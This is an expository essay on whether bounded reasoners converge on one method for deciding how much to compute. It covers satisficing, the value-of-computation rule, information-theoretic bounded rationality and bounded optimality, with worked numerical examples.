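# Do bounded reasoners converge on one general method for deciding how much to compute?

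## The question and what convergence could mean

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when thinking takes time and effort. The standard theory of choice ignores that time and effort, and in 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of the problem this causes. A person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. Under expected-utility theory, which ranks actions by the value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, she should act on everything that follows logically from what she knows. Every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the theory requires her to calculate the digit even when the calculation costs more than the prize. *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, by the economist Barton Lipman (1991), opens with the passage in which Savage gives this example and then asks whether the theory could account for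 the time and effort of thinking, or whether that would entail paradox.

Suppose the prize is $10 for naming the digit correctly. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1, and the calculation can add at most $9. If the computer time costs $20, she should guess. This decision is easy only because she knows what the calculation would cost and that it would give her the correct digit. Usually she would know neither. She would then have to think about how much to think, which also takes effort, and it isn't obvious where that stops.

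The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage, called the problem entirely general, and an example of Lipman's shows why it has little to do with pi. An agent can take $100, or he can take a gamble that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. He knows the number and the rule, so in one sense he has all the information he needs. But he doesn't know what that information implies, and Lipman takes limited rationality to consist in this kind of ignorance. It also gives the agent more than two options. He can take the $100, take the gamble, test the number on a computer, or look for a quicker check that would catch most non-primes.

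People, firms and computer programs all have to decide when to stop thinking and act. The question is whether the capable ones come to make that decision by one general method or by shortcuts that differ from problem to problem.

### The basic terms

A bounded reasoner is an agent with too little time, memory or computing power to work out the best action in every case. Humans are one example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates human limits with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in short-term memory. The perfectly rational person of economic theory, by contrast, makes judgments that always follow the principle of maximising utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell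 and Subramanian say that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because selecting an action takes computation and computation takes time. They add that being right eventually is of little use, since a chess program might be certain to find the correct move but take 10^50 times too long to do it.

Chess also illustrates the difference between object-level and metalevel reasoning. Object-level reasoning is about the problem itself, such as working out what Black can do if White takes the bishop. Metalevel reasoning is about which object-level reasoning to do, such as whether to spend another minute on the bishop line. Metareasoning means choosing which computations to perform, and when to stop, by weighing their expected benefits against the time and other resources they are expected to use.

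A heuristic is a quick procedure that ignores some of the available information or skips some of the possible computation. For example, a chess player might consider only checks and captures. An agent applies a fixed heuristic whenever its trigger occurs, without estimating whether more or less computation would be better. A program that looks exactly six moves ahead on every turn, whether the position is a drawn ending or a sharp attack, follows a fixed heuristic. If it sometimes stopped at four moves because it estimated that looking further was unlikely to change its choice, it would be doing some metareasoning, even if crude.

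Two more terms describe what metareasoning has to work with. An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever its user stops it, and the answer usually improves the longer it runs. Many game programs search one move deep, then two, then three, keeping the best move found so far so that they have one to play when time runs out. An algorithm's performance profile is the quality of its answer as a function of running time. In an invented example, a chess program finds the best move in 60% of positions after one second, 75% after ten seconds and 80% after a hundred. Someone who has that profile can judge whether five more percentage points are worth another ninety seconds, instead of guessing or following a habit.

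### Satisficing and type II rationality

Two early proposals still shape the argument. The older comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which he published in 1955. He wanted to replace the all-seeing "economic man" with an agent whose behaviour was compatible with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. (The phrase "bounded rationality" is not in the paper. It first appeared in 1957, as Competition Policy International notes in reprinting the article, and it has since spread to a wide range of descriptive and normative theories.)

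Simon's central idea is satisficing. The agent has an aspiration level, which is the least it will accept as good enough. It looks at options one after another and takes the first that meets that level. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't, so an agent that starts with too high a level won't search forever.

The saving can be very large. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations. He then tried two positions from actual games, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move, and needed fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions examined by one person are thin evidence about chess players in general, and Simon offered the result as a rough estimate. But the gap between the two numbers is so wide that the saving would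 still be very large if the estimate were badly off.

The other proposal comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II, as quoted by Russell and Subramanian, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Under a time limit, a type II chess player would examine the sequence of positions that led to the best choice of move, among all the sequences it could finish in time. Good also suggested a fairly simple procedure for controlling a chess program's search. Russell and Subramanian judge it nearly practical but far from optimal, and they note that finding the ideal sequence of positions may itself take an extremely large amount of computation.

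Satisficing and type II rationality can be compatible, and economists have sometimes treated one as a form of the other. In 1961, George Stigler described a buyer of a second-hand car who searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. Simon replied in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that this requires the buyer to estimate the marginal costs and returns of search in a situation already too complicated for him to optimise. But he allowed in the same lecture that an aspiration level that keeps adapting might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as an optimal search that takes search costs into account. Both remarks can be true, because Good's definition specifies what counts as thinking the right amount, while Simon's procedure is something an agent can carry out. An agent might satisfy the definition by following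 the procedure, without knowing the definition.

### Standard, method and behaviour

Bounded reasoners could converge in at least three senses. They might converge on a standard for what counts as a good use of computation, or on a method for finding one. Or they might converge only on behaviour, meaning how long they think about which problems and where they stop.

Simon's example of selling a house separates the three. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, a seller sets an acceptance price each day and sells as soon as an offer exceeds it. If she knows how probable the various offers are, she can compute the best price for each day by working backwards from the last day. Each day's best price equals what she can expect to get if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later prices optimally.

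In an invented example, she gets one offer on each of three days, equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell the house by the third day. The third day's offer will average $15,000, so on the second day she should accept anything above $15,000. She then has an even chance of selling on the second day, at an average of $17,500, and otherwise sells on the third day at an average of $15,000. Her expected price if she rejects the first offer is therefore $16,250, so on the first day she should accept anything above that. Before any offer arrives, her expected sale price is about $16,953.

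Her neighbour has an identical house and faces the same run of offers. He doesn't calculate any probabilities. He has watched other houses sell, and he starts high and comes down, roughly as Simon thought people do. He asks $17,000 on the first day and $15,500 on the second, and on the third he accepts whatever he is offered.

Both sellers share a standard, the highest expected price after subtracting the cost of deciding. Their methods have almost nothing in common, but their behaviour is nearly identical, since in about 89 sales out of 100 they would accept the same offer on the same day. The neighbour's expected price is about $16,916, some $37 less than hers. If the backward calculation took her more than $37 worth of time and trouble, he did better by their shared standard.

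The same point applies on a much larger scale in economics. Demand curves slope downwards, meaning that people buy less of a good when its price rises. This slope cannot show which decision rule people use, although economists have often taken it as a sign that consumers maximise utility. Simon cites Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the classical theory but showed in 1962 that many other rules produce the same slope, including some that Becker classed as irrational. A higher price shrinks the set of things a household can afford, which reduces purchases almost regardless of how the household decides.

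Reasoners who share a method can also behave differently when their costs, deadlines or odds differ, so different behaviour doesn't show that their methods differ. If the calculating seller has ten days instead of three, she will turn down some first-day offers that she would have taken before, though her method hasn't changed.

### One agent or many

"Converge" can also refer to one agent or to many. A single agent converges when its way of deciding settles down as it learns, as when someone who sells houses for a living tries several pricing habits over the years and then keeps one. Many agents converge when they arrive at the same way of deciding from different starting points. Neither implies the other. Every seller in a town might settle into a different stable habit. Or they might all price the same way from their first sale because they read the same handbook, but that agreement would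 not be evidence that the problem leads sellers to that method.

The question is mainly whether many agents converge on the same method, and learning by a single agent is one way they could do so. It is also whether that method is general, which is a separate issue. If all capable reasoners ended up with the same forty shortcuts, each tied to its own kind of problem, they would have converged, but not on a general method.

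### Four positions

Researchers have defended four main answers.

- There is one rule for valuing computation, which is to keep computing while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost, and capable reasoners follow it or approximate it.
- There is one program, or one kind of program, that comes close to the best any program could do on the same machine (a property that computer scientists call bounded optimality) over a very wide range of problems, and capable reasoners end up running something like it.
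- There is a toolbox of fixed heuristics, each suited to certain environments, and being a capable reasoner is largely a matter of having the right tools for the environments one lives in.
- There is a selector, some part of the agent that learns from experience which strategy to use on which problem, so that what capable reasoners share is a way of learning to choose rather than a formula or a set of shortcuts.

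Some of these answers are about different things, so someone could accept the rule in the first as a standard and also hold that real agents meet it with a toolbox.

The positions conflict on four points. The first is whether and how the regress ends, since deciding how to decide seems to require a further decision. The second is when choosing a strategy is still worthwhile, since the choice uses up some of the time the strategy was supposed to save. The third and fourth are empirical questions about how people and trained AI systems divide their effort between problems. Behavior can be weak evidence on these questions, as the house sellers show. An observer who saw only their sales could tell them apart only if the first day's offer fell between $16,250 and $17,000, or if both had turned down the first offer and the second fell between $15,000 and $15,500.

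## One rule: compute while the expected gain exceeds the cost

The case for a single rule begins with the fact that thinking is an action. It takes time and has consequences, mainly that the agent may choose differently afterward. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that outward actions and computations may draw on the same limited time and energy, which the agent must then divide between them. The theory of choice already covers decisions about how to use limited resources, since it ranks every option by expected utility, and it applies to computations once they count as options.

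*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson borrowed from an existing theory of the value of information and Good proposed the idea independently. In the 1980s several computer scientists tried to build it into programs, including Eric Horvitz, who worked on systems that help physicians make diagnoses.

Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* splits the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best available action. The inference-related value is the utility lost through the thinking itself, for example because an expert system's work causes delay or because a physician struggles to understand why it recommends what it does. The net value of more computation is the increase in object-related value minus the added loss.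 Horvitz also lists "cease computing and act" among the agent's strategies, so the agent needs no separate principle for when to stop.

Someone who accepts this rule can still use many shortcuts. Horvitz points out that under time pressure a rough approximation often has a higher expected value than a complete analysis, because the complete analysis arrives late. He also allows that under severe pressure a general default policy may be worth more than any computed result. A defender of the toolbox could agree with all of that but would disagree with Horvitz about why a shortcut is the right one to use. For Horvitz, it is right only when its expected net benefit is higher than that of the alternatives.

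Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the rule a step-by-step form. Schut and Wooldridge summarise the scheme in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*: at every moment the agent must either deliberate or act, and it chooses by comparing their expected values.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose someone can take a safe option that pays 5, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected payoff is 4, so if she has to choose now, she should take the safe option. But suppose she can first run a computation that shows how the gamble will turn out. She would then take the gamble if it pays 10 and the safe option if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. That is 2 more than she would get without the computation, so she should run it if it costs less than 2.

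If the payoffs are divided by 100, the odds stay the same and the computation is just as informative, but it raises her expected payoff by only 0.02, from 0.05 to 0.07. If the computation costs 0.5, it is worth doing in the original problem, where it gains her 2, but in the smaller one it costs 25 times what it gains. By the same rule, she should then take the safe option without computing.

Leaving aside its cost, a computation like this can't have a negative expected value, because she can ignore the result. Its value comes entirely from cases where the result changes what she does. If the gamble paid 4 instead of 10, she would take the safe option whatever she learned, so even a perfect answer would be worth nothing.

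Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give the general definition, which they take from Russell and Wefald. Write b for the agent's current beliefs and c for a possible computation. Then:

VOC(c, b) = (expected payoff of the final decision if the agent performs c and then continues optimally) − (expected payoff of the best action given b) − (expected cost of c and of the computations that follow it)

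Stopping has a value of computation (VOC) of zero. The agent performs the computation with the highest VOC, and when none is above zero, it stops and takes the action that looks best. The assumption that the agent continues optimally matters because the value of a computation depends on what the agent will do with the result, which may include more computing.

The definition also requires the agent to have beliefs about the results of computations it hasn't run, and the value of a computation can depend heavily on those beliefs. Lipman's agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 unless a 500-digit number is prime. About one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. If he treats his number as a random draw, the gamble is almost certain to pay, and a test would gain him $100 only if the number is prime, so it is worth about nine cents. But if he suspects that whoever offers such gambles picks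 a prime half the time, the same test is worth $50. Both calculations follow the rule, which doesn't specify which belief he should hold. Horvitz says that a system of this kind often needs extensive knowledge of how its own inference strategies are likely to perform, as well as knowledge of the subject.

The agent must also measure the cost of thinking in the same units as the value of a better decision, so that it can subtract one from the other. For a medical system, that means deciding how much accuracy would justify a minute's delay, and how to weigh accuracy and speed against a clear explanation. Horvitz and his colleagues were asking physicians in intensive care and tissue pathology to specify these trade-offs.

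### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

An agent usually needs several computations to settle a question, so it has to plan a sequence of them. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that each action leads to other states, and the rewards along the way. The states usually describe the outside world, but in a metalevel decision process they describe the agent's beliefs, or the record of results that produced those beliefs. The actions are computations, plus one action that ends the process. Each computation has a cost and moves the agent to a new state of belief. The reward for stopping is the expected value of the option that looks best at that point.

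Hay and colleagues study the case where an agent chooses among options of unknown value and can run simulations of each, as a Go program does when it plays out imaginary games after a candidate move. They distinguish this from the "bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever each pull pays. The gambler loses money by exploring a bad machine, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Some successful Go programs used bandit algorithms to choose their simulations. Hay and colleagues think those algorithms explore poor-looking moves too little and lack a rule for when to stop.

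Several of their results are about how long an ideal reasoner would think. On average, it performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the gamble above, perfect information is worth 2, so if each computation costs 0.5, the ideal reasoner averages at most four computations, whatever they are. It also eventually stops with probability one, because a policy with an infinite expected number of computations would have an infinitely bad expected outcome.

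The actual number of simulations can still exceed any limit. In one of the paper's examples, one option is known to succeed half the time, and the other succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that it has the higher rate, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If the cost per simulation is low enough, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. From a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie four times in nine. (The paper says one in three, but the success rates it assumes imply four in nine.) The chance that the reasoner is still undecided after 20 simulations is about 3 in 10,000. In such a run, the total cost of simulating can exceed the value of the decision. Continuing is still the best policy,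 because past costs can't be recovered and each tie returns the reasoner to its starting position.

For other problems, Hay and colleagues prove a limit on the number of simulations worth running. Suppose the uncertain option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a success is worth 1. If each simulation costs k, the ideal reasoner never runs more than 1/(4k) − 3 of them, which is 22 when k is 0.01. The limit exists because the more results the reasoner has averaged, the less one more can shift the average, until no single result could be worth its cost.

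Another of their examples shows that an agent can't always follow the rule by scoring each option separately. One option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent can find out exactly what either is worth, but each check takes 0.2 off its payoff. It already knows the value of a third option. If that value is 0, the agent should first check the option with the wider range. If it is 1, the agent should start with the other uncertain option. The two uncertain options are the same in both cases, so no score based only on an option's own prospects could give the right order each time. To follow the rule exactly, the agent has to consider all the options together. In realistic problems this takes too much computation, so programs have to approximate the rule.

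### Looking one step ahead

The oldest approximation values each computation as if it were the last. The agent estimates how much better its choice would be, on average, if it ran the computation and then acted immediately, and subtracts the cost of computing. Researchers call the result the myopic value of computation. It is far easier to calculate than the true VOC because it ignores any computations that might follow.

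The shortcut works perfectly when computation has diminishing returns, meaning each step improves the decision less than the one before. It fails when steps are informative only in combination. For example, a buyer can take the same safe option, worth 5, or gamble on a second-hand pump that is worth 10 if its plug fits the buyer's socket and nothing if it doesn't. Plugs and sockets each come in two equally common sizes, and the chance that these two match is 0.4. Measuring either one costs 0.5.

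If she measures the plug and finds it is large, the chance of a match is still 0.4, so she would still take the safe option. The measurement by itself gains her nothing, and its myopic value is −0.5. The same goes for the socket. A myopic buyer therefore measures neither and takes the safe 5. But measuring both would raise her expected payoff from 5 to 7 at a cost of 1, leaving her with 6. The true VOC of the first measurement is 1, because it includes the benefit of going on to make the second.

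The failure also occurs in less neatly arranged problems. Callaway and colleagues use a forecaster who predicts whether a stock will go up or down, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Each round of thought gives her one more piece of unreliable evidence. If she starts with no idea, the first piece raises her chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3. A second piece is useless on its own, because if it agrees with the first she keeps her prediction, and if it disagrees she is back to even odds and has no reason to switch. So the myopic forecaster stops after one piece. But two more pieces together could change her mind and would raise her chance of being right to 0.7, which is worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.033.

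Callaway and colleagues compared the myopic policy on this problem with a policy whose settings they tuned by trial runs. Over the range of costs where more than one observation was worthwhile, the tuned policy did 20.3% better on average. When an observation cost 0.1 or more, the myopic value matched the true VOC exactly. The myopic shortcut is therefore misleading mainly at low costs, which is also where an agent has most reason to compute a lot.

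Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy may stop computing too early but never continues too long, because whenever it would compute, the ideal policy would too. They also describe a better approximation, the "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but only about one option at a time. A blinkered buyer would measure both the plug and the socket, since both are relevant to the pump. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy clearly outperformed all the other policies tested. The myopic policy soon reached a position where no single simulation could change its choice, and it stopped improving even when the penalty for each simulation was very small.

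Even crude versions of the rule have done well in games. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) describe an Othello program that relied on the single-step assumption, which they call "untenable in general". It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, then a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. Hay and colleagues made a similar comparison in Go on a small board. They modified a strong program to choose its simulations at the first move using estimates of the value of information, and to stop when no simulation seemed worth running. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original.

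These successes support the idea that programs should use computation where it might change the decision. But games suit this approach well, because the rules are fixed and a program can learn what a simulation is worth from thousands of similar ones. In the Go experiments, Hay and colleagues also set the cost of a simulation by trying several values and using one at which the program won often, rather than by measuring it.

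### Fredkin's paradox

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice then matters less. Someone who keeps thinking until a decision stops feeling difficult might spend the most time on the decisions that matter least. A good rule for allocating thought should prevent this, so Fredkin's paradox is a useful test of the VOC rule.

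Two choices can both look like exact ties even though only one is worth investigating. In each, one option is worth 5 for certain. The alternative is equally likely to be worth 4.9 or 5.1 in the close case, and 0 or 10 in the open case, so every option has an expected payoff of 5. But learning the alternative's true value before choosing would be worth 0.05 in the close case and 2.5 in the open one. If finding out reduces the payoff by 0.5, the agent should toss a coin in the close case and investigate in the open one. The rule passes the test here because it depends on how far apart the options might turn out to be, not on how evenly matched they seem.

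It passes only in part when the agent doesn't know beforehand that the options are close. She may have to examine two flats to discover that they are about equally good, and she will tend to examine them longest when the evidence stays balanced. This happens to the ideal reasoner too. If an uncertain option could have any success rate, the simulations will tend to go on longest when its true rate is near that of the known alternative, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. The rule adds a limit, such as the 22 simulations above, because a long balanced run is evidence that the options are close and so reduces the expected gain from further thought.

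Fredkin's pattern is therefore weak evidence against the rule when it turns up in someone's behaviour. A person who takes a little longer over close choices may be doing what an ideal reasoner would do. The evidence is much stronger if she spends an hour on two brands of toothpaste that she already knows to be almost identical. (A defender of the rule also has to explain how she can judge what a decision is worth without first thinking about that, which is where the regress begins.)

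### A rival formula

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a different single formula, which *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) attributes to their work of 2011. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set out the theory at length. Their agent starts with a default policy q, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without deliberating. Deliberation turns q into a new set of probabilities p. The agent wants a high expected utility, but it pays for moving away from its default, and it chooses p to maximise

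Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as p puts more weight on options that q made unlikely. The parameter β, which Ortega and colleagues write as α, sets the rate for converting information into units of utility. The smaller β is, the larger the penalty for departing from the default.

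The logarithm comes from a model of deliberation as search, in which an agent draws points at random from a large set until one falls inside a smaller target set. Ortega and colleagues require that the cost of narrowing the search depend only on the probability of hitting the target, that it rise as that probability falls, and that the cost of narrowing in two stages equal the sum of the two stages' costs. When an agent narrows in stages, the probabilities multiply while the costs add, and the only continuous functions that turn products into sums are logarithms. For example, halving the set twice leaves a quarter of it and costs twice as much as halving it once.

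The best p has a simple form. Define

p*(x) = q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(x) exp(βU(x)) over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(x) = (1/β)[log(p*(x)/q(x)) + log Z]. Substituting this for U(x) turns the agent's objective into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p*(x))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So the agent does best by choosing p*(x), which is proportional to q(x) exp(βU(x)).

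If two options have utilities 1 and 0, and the default picks each half the time, the better option has probability e^β / (e^β + 1).

| β | Probability of choosing the better option | Divergence from the default, in bits | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.91 |

As β approaches 0, the agent's choices approach its default. As β grows without bound, they approach those of a perfectly rational agent, who always picks the better option. Between these limits, the default affects how often the agent chooses well. If the default picks the better option only one time in ten, then at β = 3 the agent chooses that option 69% of the time instead of 95%.

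The last column comes from a procedure called rejection sampling. The agent draws an option from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. Otherwise it draws again. Here it always accepts the better option when it draws it. It accepts the worse one every time at β = 0, 37% of the time at β = 1 and 5% of the time at β = 3. This procedure selects each option with exactly the probability given by the formula. On this reading, β measures how choosy the agent is, and a choosier agent has to draw more options on average.

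The procedure resembles Simon's satisficing, with chance added. Ortega and colleagues call U* an aspiration level, and the agent stops at the first option that passes. They simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities ran from 0 to 1, with most of them well below the top. The number of policies inspected rose roughly in proportion to β, while each further increase in β added less utility. At β = 50, their set-up implies about 99 inspections on average and an expected utility of about 0.98. The average would still be about 99 inspections with ten million policies and the same spread of utilities.

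With a fixed β, this agent treats small stakes much as the VOC rule does. Only the product of β and the utilities matters, so dividing the stakes by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100. With β = 3 and the stakes reduced this way, the agent chooses the better of the two options 50.7% of the time, close to its default. It also does well on Fredkin's paradox, because when two options are equally good, it keeps its default probabilities and accepts the first option it draws.

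### What the price measures and who sets it

The two formulas measure the cost of computation differently. In the decision process of Hay and colleagues, each computation has the same cost, so the total is proportional to the number of computations. For Ortega and colleagues, the cost of a decision is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and the divergence is one component of it. Going from 10 draws to 20 therefore adds as much to the cost as going from 1,000 to 2,000. That might suit an agent that can inspect many options in parallel, as rejection sampling allows, and that cares only about elapsed time, but it doesn't suit one that uses energy or pays a fee for every draw.

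The number of draws can also change while the divergence stays the same. Rejection sampling gives the right probabilities as long as U* is at least as high as the best utility, but an agent that hasn't yet searched may not know how high that is. Suppose that in the two-option problem it sets U* at 2 instead of 1 to be safe. At β = 3 it still picks the better option 95% of the time, so its divergence from the default is still 0.72 bits. But it now rejects most draws of the better option too, so it needs about 38 draws on average instead of 1.91.

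The divergence also doesn't reflect how hard it is to evaluate each option. Ortega and colleagues assume for simplicity that evaluating an option takes a constant number of steps. Lipman's agent has only two options, so moving from an even default to a certain choice is a divergence of one bit, whether the number he has to test has five digits or 500. The divergence measures how far a decision-maker's choices depart from the default, which tracks computing time only in particular kinds of search. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats informational costs as just one important case of bounded-optimal decision-making.

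Accounts also differ on where β comes from. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), the agent has a fixed limit on how far it can move from its default, and β is whatever value makes it meet that limit. An agent with a fixed β puts less effort into choices with lower stakes, but under a fixed limit, β rises by a factor of 100 when the stakes fall by a factor of 100, so the choice probabilities don't change. The agent uses its full capacity even on a trivial choice like which toothpaste to buy, because it gains nothing by leaving any unused.

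*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) offers another account, in which the agent tries to maximise utility without weighing costs and gets interrupted. To an outside observer, its choices look as if it had been trading utility against information. Because the agent can't reason about its own resource costs, the paper calls the theory "fundamentally different" from Russell's metareasoning. Ortega and colleagues adopt this view partly to avoid the regress, which they think makes metareasoning unworkable as a formal solution. On this account, β summarises when the interruptions come and isn't something anyone chooses.

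A chess player whose clock runs out and a shopper who trades effort against savings could both fit the formula, although only the shopper is making a trade-off, so a good fit is weaker evidence that reasoners share a method. With two options that are equally likely by default, any tendency to pick the better one corresponds to some positive β, so an observer who can choose a new β for each problem can always make the formula fit. It becomes testable when β has to stay the same across problems. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the alternative has a β of 1, and she should pick it 95% of the time when it is worth 3 more. If her rate stays at 73%, a fixed limit on computation describes her better than a fixed trade-off between computation and gain.

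## One program that is nearly optimal everywhere

The VOC rule applies to one decision at a time, and real agents run programs that only approximate it. Some of these programs do better than others over a lifetime of decisions, so Russell and Subramanian defined optimality for programs instead of individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better, on average, in the environments it may face.

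Write V(l, M, E) for the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. Then the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all the programs M can run

The formula has no separate penalty for time spent computing. A program that computes for too long acts too late, which lowers V.

On a real machine such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can run at most 2^(67 million) different programs. That number is finite, so at least one of those programs has the highest expected score at chess under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian do not identify that program.

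They prefer this standard to what they call metalevel rationality, their reading of Good's type II. In general no program can meet that older standard, because finding the ideal computations for each decision also takes computation. Metalevel rationality also can't justify the shortcuts that real agents need. For example, a dispatcher who always sends the nearest free taxi will sometimes make a mistake that a minute's thought would have prevented. Judged on those calls alone, she thought too little. But checking every call for such mistakes would make her slower on all the others, so the two policies can only be compared over the whole run of calls.

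*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) draws a comparison with a predictor chosen from a limited class of models. The best model in the class may predict a particular case poorly, but it has the lowest average error of any model available.

A bounded-optimal program may do no metareasoning at all. Russell and Subramanian study agents whose programs are fixed sequences of decision procedures, such as a mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks of different sizes. If the sorter has a known deadline for each letter, the best program runs a single network, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If each second has a fixed cost, the best program is again a single network, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting the cost of its running time. Only when the deadline is uncertain can a sequence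 do better, with a quick network first and slower ones after it. In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the most productive letter rate, on the same hardware. In all three cases the designer does the weighing of costs and benefits beforehand, and the sorter just runs what it has. (Russell and Subramanian also prove that a learning system can come close to the best such program.)

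### The best program depends on the machine

Bounded optimality gives reasoners a common standard, but on its face it predicts that they will use different methods. Russell and Subramanian have a small example that shows why. An agent has three decision procedures:

- r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

Quality is the expected reward for acting on the procedure's advice. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds. When it comes, the agent acts on the advice of the best procedure it has finished, and it gets no reward if it has finished none.

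Running r1 and then r2 gives the agent nothing to act on for the first 2 seconds, quality 0.2 for the next 5, and quality 0.5 for the last 3. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running r2 alone does equally well, and no sequence does better. On a machine four times faster, r3 takes only 1.75 seconds, and running it alone becomes one of the best programs, with an expected reward of 0.5775, compared with 0.4375 for r1 and then r2. The best program also depends on the environment. If the deadline always came at 8 seconds, the agent on the slower machine should run r3 alone for a reward of 0.7.

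If three procedures and one deadline are enough to produce this, there is little reason to expect a brain and a data centre to end up with the same program. The best program may not even be recognisable as a method. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

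### Allowing for a faster machine

Their reply begins by relaxing the standard. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how fast their running times grow with the size of the problem, and they ignore constant factors. By that measure, two sorting algorithms count as equally good if one always takes three times as long as the other. Russell and Subramanian carry this over to agents. A program l has asymptotic bounded optimality if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

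V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V* is the program's worst result over environments of complexity n. So the program may do worse than other programs on equal hardware, but one fixed speedup is enough for it to match any of them. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because each program determines how long it runs.

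This makes small differences between machines unimportant. Russell and Subramanian speculate that the best designs, in this relaxed sense, should stay the same over fairly wide variations in speed, memory and the complexity of the environment. They exclude machines so small that a slight change alters the best design and machines so powerful that they can compute the best action outright. If they are right, we have a strong reason to expect convergence among reasoners of similar power. They offer little evidence, since the largest system in the paper is the simulated mail sorter.

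The time pressure can still differ from one environment to the next, and a universal program handles this. It runs a program that is good for a 1-second deadline, then one for a 2-second deadline, then 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best result so far.

Doubling the deadlines limits how much time the program can waste. Suppose another program answers after 5 seconds. The program for the 8-second deadline does at least as well as any program that takes 5 seconds, and all the runs up to the end of that deadline take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times faster finishes them in less than 4 seconds. In general, the first deadline long enough for a given program is less than twice the time that program needs, and all the runs through that deadline take less than twice the deadline, so the total is less than four times the time needed. If the separate programs are optimal only up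 to a constant factor, a speedup of four times the largest of those constants is enough.

A contract algorithm has to know its running time in advance. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein et al. work out the best order for running such algorithms when they may be interrupted. On a single processor, no order can guarantee that the slowdown, compared with knowing the interruption time in advance, stays below a factor of four.

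In the example, the agent can't finish any program within 1 second. The best program is r1 for both 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 for 8 seconds, so the universal program runs r1, r1 and r3. On the faster machine it finishes the first r1 after 0.5 seconds and r3 after 2.75 seconds, so its expected reward is 0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 = 0.5525.

| Program | Expected reward on the original machine | On a machine four times faster |
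|---|---|---|
| r1, then r2 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| r3 alone | 0.21 | 0.5775 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.5525 |

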